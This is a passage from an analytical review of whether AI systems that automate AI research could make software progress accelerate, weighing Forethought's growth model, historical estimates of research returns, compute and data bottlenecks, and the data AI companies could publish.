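The model assumes that λ and β stay constant while A rises a thousandfold or a millionfold. Forethought defends the general form of the equation by pointing to other technologies. Over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels have each fallen by a roughly constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production. Similarly, in whole economies, research effort and income per person have both grown exponentially, but at different rates.

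These comparisons make the equation a reasonable starting point, but they are indirect. Cumulative production isn't the same as cumulative research, and in all these cases people did the work, and did more of it every year. Forethought accepts that some other relationship might fit better and that a mistake here could overturn its analysis. Cunningham and colleagues prefer not to assume constant exponents, which allows for their growth spurts. For example, r could start at 1.2 and fall below 1 after a few doublings.

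The step from L to A also assumes that a method that halves the computation needed to train a model halves the computation needed to run one, which isn't necessarily true. Forethought infers from research on the best model size that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the computation needed to run a model by a factor of between two and four. At the low end of that range, the number of copies grows only with the square root of A. The growth rate of A is then A^(λ/2−β), and progress accelerates only if r is above 2.

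Better training also produces more capable models, and a more capable researcher can be worth more than an extra copy. Forethought therefore counts software as having doubled whenever an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies. This makes research effort proportional to software by definition, but measuring r now requires an uncertain judgment about how many extra copies a given improvement in ability is worth.

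Full automation matters because a small amount of remaining human work can prevent an explosion. Aghion and colleagues treat research as a collection of tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is below one, a large amount of work on some tasks can't make up for a shortage on others. The people doing the last few tasks then limit the speed of the whole process, however fast the machines are.

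Partial automation can still help in that case. If AI takes over a constant share of the remaining human tasks each year, the same number of people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher steady rate without exploding. But if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, growth can explode with only half of the tasks automated, as long as new ideas raise output strongly enough. The result depends on both how many tasks AI can do and how well tasks can substitute for each other.

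Charles Jones returned to this problem in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. He points out that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. The comparison shows how little a huge increase in one input can achieve when other inputs haven't kept up, but it can't rule out a large gain from AI, because a desktop computer isn't an automated researcher.

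The model also holds computing power fixed, so it leaves out the chips that a successful AI company would buy, which would make progress faster. But in its simplest form, the equation also ignores the computing power that researchers need for experiments. The equation sets no ceiling on A, so when r is above 1, the model must fail at some point before the date on which A becomes infinite, but it can't be used to predict when.

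Finally, the model represents everything an AI can do with one number, A. Research effort depends on the number of AI researchers, how fast they think and how good their ideas are, and these can have different effects. Under its central assumptions, Forethought calculates that thirty times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think thirty times faster would make it 5.5 times faster. Speeding up researchers helps more because it doesn't add colleagues who get in each other's way. An improvement that makes a model cheaper to run could therefore affect the next round of research differently from one that makes the model faster, even if both count as a doubling of A.

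Cunningham and colleagues raise a larger problem with using one number. An AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. They separate the "narrow" abilities that help with AI research from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy, and show that algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while broad abilities do not. This seems most likely where a computer can check results quickly, as it can with a program's speed. An r above 1 would then mean faster and faster progress at making AI efficient, with an unknown amount of progress at everything else.

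## Estimates from the history of AI research

People have been improving AI algorithms for decades, so researchers can estimate r from past progress without waiting for AI to take over the work. They need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency rose and how fast research effort rose. If both grew at steady rates, the growth equation for human researchers gives:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

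The method can estimate r, but not λ and β separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, every pair of λ and β with the right ratio fits the data equally well. So even a perfect estimate of r would not determine how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, which depends on λ.

### Estimates by field

Erdil and colleagues first tried the method on the American economy. They measured progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, which makes r about 0.27. A more careful statistical fit gave 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.06 once they excluded negative values of λ. If r is 0.25, doubling research effort raises productivity by only about a fifth.

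The same data are weak evidence that research effort had any effect. Effort and productivity rose so smoothly together that 66 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured effort made no difference. It would be strange if research did nothing for productivity, but evidence that it does has to come from outside this dataset.

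They then turned to software. For chess, they used Stockfish, an open-source program with a public record of how much stronger each version became. To convert rating points into efficiency, they counted a gain of about 100 points as equal to a doubling of computing power. Forethought lists the central estimates for chess and four other kinds of software, which are shown here with the figure for the whole economy.

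| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | Output from given labour and capital | 0.25 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computation for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Computation for a common type of planning problem | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Training computation for a given accuracy | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed for a given performance | 1.6 |
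| Boolean satisfiability | Computation for a type of logic problem | 3.5 |

Four of the five software estimates are above 1. This is the main historical evidence that automated AI research could accelerate, but it is not strong. Image recognition is the most relevant field in the table, and its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which is consistent with progress either slowing down or speeding up quickly. The interval also doesn't account for possible error in the measure of research effort. Forethought adds that a preliminary Epoch AI analysis found r to be at least as high for language models.

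Forethought also makes a much rougher calculation for algorithms of every kind. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Forethought is right to advise particular caution with this estimate, since most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm. Progress also varied widely between families. Close to half hardly improved, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in less than a year.

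### How Forethought arrived at 0.4 to 3.6

The growth model's results depended on a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Forethought got these figures by adjusting the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 five times to fit a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | History of image recognition | 1.4 |
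| × 2 | Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Post-training and scaffolds bring further gains | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row is a compromise between two indirect kinds of evidence. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, a factor of 1.7 would have put Forethought's central estimate at about 1.0, which is the threshold, and a factor of 2.5 would have put it well above that, at about 1.5.

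The factor of 9/16 has better support. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of image recognition doubled every 9 months, but researchers were moving to larger machines throughout that period, and there may have been new easy discoveries to make at each size. OpenAI largely avoided this problem by measuring the computation needed to reach one fixed level of accuracy, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

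In the final step, Forethought guesses that software could become about ten billion times more efficient before reaching a limit, and that r falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain until it reaches zero. It then allows for three tenfold gains by 2030.

The ends of the range are 1.2 divided by three and 1.2 multiplied by three. The factor of three is a judgement about how wrong the estimate could be, not a statistical result. Forethought's probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate comes from the same range, 58% of which lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale, so it isn't separate evidence.

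An earlier Forethought report used a similar method to reach a best guess of 1 to 4, then halved it to 0.5 to 2 to account for the fixed stock of chips. The halved range also includes 1.

### What counts as research effort

Nobody has a direct record of the effort that went into better algorithms, so these studies count published papers or researchers instead. Paper counts miss the work that companies keep secret. Headcounts weight all researchers equally, although the average researcher may be better or worse after a decade of rapid hiring.

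Ideas also move between fields. Most language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and this technique became popular through work on image recognition. Counting only language papers leaves that work out, but including every image-recognition paper adds much research that never helped language models. Economists have the same difficulty in other fields. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom and colleagues, who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they couldn't total the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

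The choice of whom to count as research effort matters because a small new field grows faster than the larger field around it. Erdil and colleagues point out that the effort behind chess programs could mean the few people who write the best ones or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. If efficiency and the small group both double every year, while the large group doubles every two years, the same progress in chess gives an r of 1 when we count the small group and 2 when we count the large one.

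Estimates of r for language models are probably too low if they count only research effort at AI companies. Staff and computing power have almost certainly grown more slowly at universities than at the leading companies, so including academic research would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r. The correction would be small if academic ideas rarely work at the scale of the largest models.

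Leaving out computing power creates an error in the opposite direction. The number of chips available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate that counts only people overstates their contribution. If much of the past progress came from the extra chips, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the estimate implies. The two contributions are hard to separate in past data because researchers and chips both increased quickly at the same time. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the number of experiments could keep rising even with a fixed number of chips.

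Even a perfect record of the past would cover only a narrow range of conditions. Research effort at AI companies has grown two- or threefold a year, whereas automation could multiply it by thousands or more in a short time. The growth equation doesn't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. If λ is 0.6, a millionfold increase in researchers immediately makes progress about 4,000 times faster in the equation, even though experiments would still take time to run. Nobody has observed anything like this in any field.

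### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is as hard to measure as research effort. Researchers usually estimate how much of a gain in capability comes from extra computation and credit the rest to algorithms, so any error in the first estimate also distorts the second.

Published estimates of efficiency gains in language models range from about 3 to 10 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that pretraining efficiency tripled each year. Forethought reports its 95% interval as about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, put the gain at about six times a year. A 2026 estimate by Anson Ho, which also covers post-training and other software, is ten times a year. Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27 times, and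 a tenfold gain to 1,000 times.

The estimates disagree partly because they include different things. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements to post-training or scaffolds often helped more on particular kinds of task than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and a study of pretraining leaves out all of these gains. But scope can't explain the whole disagreement, because Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of 3.5 times a year that covers the same full range of software as the tenfold estimate.

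The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the task. In OpenAI's older measurements, training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation, and every 25 days for the video game Dota. The faster rates come from shorter periods and rougher analyses, but the differences suggest that no single benchmark can represent algorithmic progress in general.

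Estimates for recent models have a more basic problem because companies have mostly stopped publishing how much computation they use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some of this information in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that outsiders' estimates of their training computation have typically been too high.

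If that is true of the industry as a whole, outsiders have probably been underestimating algorithmic progress. Suppose a new model's capabilities correspond to a hundredfold rise in effective compute. Someone who believes training compute rose tenfold will attribute the remaining factor of ten to algorithms. If training compute actually rose only fourfold, algorithms contributed a factor of 25.

Computing power remains important even if the rate of progress is higher. Kaplan describes it as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. His statement about where recent gains came from is not a prediction of what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

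A finding by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) makes that question harder. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found that pretraining efficiency improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Many advances therefore seem to pay off only in combination with a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computation:

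capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 100 adds nothing until the company has more computation. If progress worked this way, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful improvements, however good their ideas were.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies expected their training runs to grow, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could design algorithms for smaller runs, as university groups already do. The historical record can't show which explanation is right, because the leading companies have never had to work for long with a fixed amount of computation.

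### Is the loop strong enough now?

Historical values of r describe what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They trace an improvement around the loop: extra research effort makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, and the model adds to research effort. Each step has a strength, and progress accelerates if the product of the three is greater than 1:

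returns to research × effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1

**The returns to research** are again r, but with effort measured more broadly. Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, experiment compute and the compute used to run AI researchers. They weight the growth of each by its share of spending, because a company trying to get the most from its budget will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. Staff and experiment compute have both roughly tripled each year, so effort has too, as long as running AI researchers took up only a small part of the budget. If efficiency also triples each year, as estimated, r is 1.

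**The effect of efficiency on capability** is the best measured of the three. Comparing models' ECI scores with the computation used to train them gives a value of 6.5, which means a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. This estimate assumes that better algorithms are interchangeable with more computation, but the finding by Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on that.

**The effect of capability on research effort** is the weak point because there is almost no evidence about its size. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large it would have to be for the product of the three values to exceed 1. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research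 at least 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a researcher uplift of about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives:

1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.59

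On these figures, the loop is too weak to keep accelerating by itself. A 1% increase in research effort would eventually produce another 0.59%, then another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. If the three values stayed constant, AI would still more than double the long-run effect of hiring people and buying chips.

This condition generalizes the threshold at r = 1. In the simple growth model, AI does all the research and a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and only r remains. In the current estimate they multiply to about 0.59, so r would have to exceed 1.7 before progress accelerated. As AI takes over more of the research, a gain in efficiency should add more to research effort, and a lower r would be enough.

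An r of 1.7 is well within the range implied by the disputed rates of algorithmic progress. In the table, research effort is still assumed to triple each year, and only the growth of efficiency changes.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |

In this model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining when the product passes 1, which happens when efficiency grows about 6.5-fold a year. The tenfold estimate is above that threshold, but it doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because faster progress may result from faster growth in effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year,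 the same tenfold progress implies a lower r.

The 9% is at least as uncertain. It comes from the researchers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold uplift is very likely too high. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that researcher uplift at Anthropic is plausibly above two. If it were exactly two, the gain would be 4.4% per point and the product about 0.3. The uplift also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort, so the effect on total effort should be smaller still.

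But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the condition depends on what the next point will add. Suppose the first eight points multiplied productivity by only 1.3. The other eight must then have tripled it to reach a factor of four. That is about 15% per point, which is roughly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has probably been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

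They also describe a second way to estimate this effect, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the existing one. Past studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. This seems to make acceleration much less likely, but the range comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

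The calculation is most useful for showing which measurements would settle the matter. In a July 2026 note on the paper, Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### What companies could publish

AI companies already have, or could collect, much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could share.

| Unknown quantity | Data that would help |
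|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Computation used to train models since 2024, including post-training, and efficiency gains at several scales |
| Growth of research effort | Staff numbers by role and seniority, and yearly research spending adjusted for changes in prices |
| Importance of each input | Spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI for research |
| How well labour can replace experiment compute | Trials that give teams random amounts of each, or a survey of managers |
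| AI's contribution to research | Controlled trials with more capable models, results on real training problems, interviews with staff, and the share of technical advances that AI produced |

Some of these requests would be easy to meet. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would only be opinions, but these managers regularly make decisions about such resources. The randomised trials would give much better evidence but would be far more burdensome, because some teams would have to work with fewer resources than the company would normally give them.

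Companies have begun to publish a little of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures for how much of its research and development AI performs and how it divides its computing power. The computing figures help with the third row of the table, although they leave out spending on staff.

Other information is likely to stay private because it would help competitors. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Publishing this evidence might not have settled the question, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were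 uncertain how to put it together.

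## Computing power and other limits on the speed of research

An AI company that automated its research could have the equivalent of far more researchers than the thousands that leading companies now employ. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needed as much computing power to run as today's models, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

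Those researchers would still have to test their ideas. Suppose each idea needs an experiment that uses 1% of the company's experiment compute for a week. The company can test 100 ideas a week, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. Each researcher would get an experiment every ten weeks if there were a thousand of them, and about every 192 years if there were a million. The extra researchers can still help by picking better ideas and designing tests that use less compute, but nobody knows how far that makes up for a shortage of experiments.

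### How easily labour can replace experiments

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input, such as research labour, can replace another, such as experiment compute. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of labour can manage without much more compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits research progress. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, as with engines and car bodies.

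The usual formula for research effort F, given labour L and experiment compute K, is:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ). In the table, labour and compute have equal weight, and labour increases 100-fold while compute stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
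|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ changes the threshold for an explosion in the growth model. If σ is above 1, the returns to research (r) still have to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the weight has to exceed 1, so with equal weights r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion is possible only if each discovery makes the next one easier. They find that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

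This threshold applies to the very long run. If σ is 0.83, an explosion in the strict sense is impossible, but research effort could still rise up to 32-fold before reaching the cap.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. The observations run from 2014 to 2024, but only DeepMind's span the whole period.

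They had no record of how research went with different mixes of labour and compute, so they used relative prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per researcher. It will use far more if compute can easily do the researchers' job, and hardly any more if it can't. In the model:

compute per researcher = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

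The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If that is right, labour and compute can easily substitute for each other, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute as an input with the number of frontier-scale experiments, meaning those close in size to the company's largest training runs. Researchers may need experiments this large because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. As the largest runs grow, the same amount of compute allows fewer such experiments. With this input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra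 frontier-scale experiments.

The answer reverses because raw compute became cheaper relative to wages, while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive as training runs grew. For example, if wages double, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and the largest training run grows a thousandfold, then relative to wages an operation becomes 20 times cheaper and a frontier-scale experiment becomes 50 times more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout the period. Judged by the price of raw compute, they were moving towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute and labor were good substitutes. Judged by the price of frontier-scale experiments, they were spending more of their budget on something whose relative price was rising, so they probably can't do without it.

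Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments is the same for every company in every year. Once the calculation controls for training compute, only headcount varies, so the estimate near zero comes entirely from how headcount moved with prices. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu warn that this second estimate "could be badly wrong".

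The baseline estimate rests on better data but is less stable than it first appears. It falls to 1.49 with only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of their threshold. Even then, the cap on research might not matter in practice for a long time, since with equal weights it would be about 325 times the current research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair.

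The weights matter as well as σ. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Their main model treats experiment compute as the only input to better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they add human labour as an input, with σ set to 1, halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

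### Could small experiments be enough?

Tom Davidson replies to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics often take their values of σ from other industries, where estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, those values imply that unlimited AI labour could make software progress between 2 and 100 times faster. Davidson points out that the ratio of labour to capital often varies by only a factor of two in the studies behind these estimates, whereas automation could change it by a factor of many thousands.

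The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. A smarter researcher can choose more informative experiments and stop hopeless ones early. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who compared a company where everyone is as good as its median employee with one where everyone is as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are about the effect of researchers' ability, which the studies of other industries leave out.

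Davidson also argues that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This doesn't help if the experiments have to keep up with the largest models, since those models also benefit from the better algorithms. Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute for one full-scale run if results from runs a thousandth of the frontier size carry over to full scale. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't change their conclusion. To escape the limit, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller runs, moving from a thousandth of the frontier size to a ten-thousandth and then to a millionth. GovAI notes that some extrapolations from very small scales already work and that more research could plausibly improve them,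 but considers the question open.

Davidson has a better argument from history. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier-scale experiments fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, but it is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time. Some of the measured progress may also have come from the larger runs, given the earlier finding that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale.

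Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because he considers a ceiling below 30 times today's speed somewhat implausible. This range is an informed opinion, not a measurement. The value of σ matters more as the labour supply grows. With a hundredfold increase in labour, research effort rises 6-fold at the bottom of the range and 10-fold at the top. With a 100,000-fold increase, it rises 20-fold at the bottom and 316-fold at the top. Despite these limits, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

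The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected abundant AI labour to get much more out of limited compute. They suggested it could run smaller experiments, catch subtle bugs and work on improvements that need little computation, such as scaffolds. But they thought progress might be only 2 to 20 times faster, because experiments take time to run. If those guesses are upper limits, they imply a σ between 0.5 and 0.81, mostly below Davidson's range.

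### Measuring substitution directly

A company could measure σ without relying on prices by running the trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose, in which teams get random amounts of labour and experiment compute. The differences between teams would have to be large. The same formula with equal weights predicts these results for a team that gets extra labour but no extra compute:

| σ | Progress with twice the labour | Progress with ten times the labour |
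|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.38 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |

Research progress is so uneven that no realistic trial could distinguish 1.38 from 1.47. Giving one team ten times as many people as another would produce a difference that is much easier to detect, but few companies would do that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which would make such large differences affordable and would also test the kind of labour that matters for recursive self-improvement.

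Their cheaper alternative, a survey of research managers, has the same problem, because a manager would need remarkably precise judgement to tell substitutes from complements based on a doubling. Asking about a tenfold increase would be more informative, but managers have less experience with increases that large.

A single trial also couldn't resolve the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, which depends on whether research needs larger experiments as the frontier advances. To find out, a company would have to repeat the trial as its models grew and check whether the improvements teams found in small runs still worked in large ones.

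### Tasks that only people can do

Research could also stall because people still have to do part of it. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to scientific research in general:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

In this formula, f is the share of the work that AI can accelerate and S is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose AI can accelerate 90% of the work. If it does that share ten times faster, the whole project runs 5.3 times faster. If it does it a hundred times faster, the project runs 9.2 times faster. Even if AI did that share instantly, the remaining 10% would limit the speedup to tenfold.

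Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic. It assumes that a fixed share of the work stays with people and that more automated work can't reduce the need for human work. An AI company, for example, might run many more automated checks so that its managers have fewer proposals to judge. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore includes the strength of the bottlenecks in his model, along with the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

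Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the resulting ceiling. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort by no more than:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, not between labour and compute. If 90% of tasks are automated and σ is zero, research can speed up at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. The limit rises to a hundredfold when σ is 0.5, and to about 370-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. At 0.83, the highest value he considers, it is about 760,000-fold, which is hardly a limit. These values of σ come mainly from models of the wider economy, so they are weak evidence about AI research.

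The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more of the tasks. Tadepalli estimates how fast this happens from METR's measurements, in which the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combining that with the lengths of 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. In 85% of his simulations, automation moves fast enough that the tasks left to people would not prevent an explosion. The cost of running AI must also fall fast enough, and both conditions hold in only 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as a probability, and his model leaves out experiment compute.

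His calculation assumes that a model with a given time horizon can do every shorter task and no longer ones. That seems doubtful for the work that people are likely to keep doing themselves. Choosing which of two projects gets next month's computing power may take a manager ten minutes, yet be harder to automate than a week of programming. GovAI says that researchers lack data on which tasks will be hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow everything else.

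### Data and slow results

Better algorithms and more chips are of limited use without suitable training data. GovAI cites a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have also relied on human experts for examples of good work, but experts may struggle to provide useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

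In mathematics and programming, automatic checks let models produce their own training data. AI research is partly suited to this, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology is less suited, because testing a proposed drug may take months of laboratory work, and the results can be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues also separate gains that AI could repeat from one-time gains. Filtering poor text out of a pretraining dataset looks like a one-time gain, whereas AI systems might keep designing new practice problems for post-training.

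Some results take a long time even when a computer can check them. A large training run can last three months or more. If every generation of AI needed a new run of that length, a company could complete at most four generations a year, and ten generations would take two and a half years however quickly its AI researchers thought. Developers could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the runs. GovAI says it is unclear how far either approach can go.

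Adding researchers can't remove the delay if one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. Epoch AI describes an extension of the growth model that adds a limit on how much research can happen in parallel.

### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

These limits don't affect all research equally. An agent can test a change to the code that runs a finished model within minutes, but a new model architecture may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it is better. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with improvements that take little time and computing power to verify. This could lead to fast progress in some areas without explosive progress across AI research as a whole.

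Progress could accelerate only on the narrow abilities that help with AI research. For example, if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles but each 1% gain adds only half as much to broader abilities as it used to, those abilities improve no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if broader abilities depend on data that the self-improvement loop doesn't produce.

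A narrow acceleration could still have large effects. Some expect it to extend to mathematics, software and other fields where a computer can check the answer, while messier work improves slowly. The acceleration could also become broad. For example, a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost everything.

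Progress could also come in **temporary spurts**. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency four times in a row would raise overall efficiency by 33%, then 20%, 11% and 6%. Even if the process eventually needed no computation, overall efficiency would only be double what it was at the start, because the other process would still use as much computation as before.

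The spurt could resume if AI learned to improve the second process too. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. A company whose gains came almost entirely from one component could compare that component's share of the total computation with the gains so far to estimate how soon they would run out.

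## How far software could improve before it reaches a limit

A self-improvement loop can accelerate and still end soon. If the first tenfold gain takes a month and the second takes a week, but the best possible software is only a hundred times better than today's, the process ends in about five weeks. The simple growth model has no such limit, so anyone who wants to estimate the total gain has to estimate the limit separately. GovAI points out that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits, and that nobody is sure how much progress is possible before then.

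Forethought estimates that once an AI system can fully automate AI research, software could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of between one million and ten quadrillion. The estimate combines the gap between AI and the human brain with the gap between the brain and the best possible learner.

### From AI to the brain

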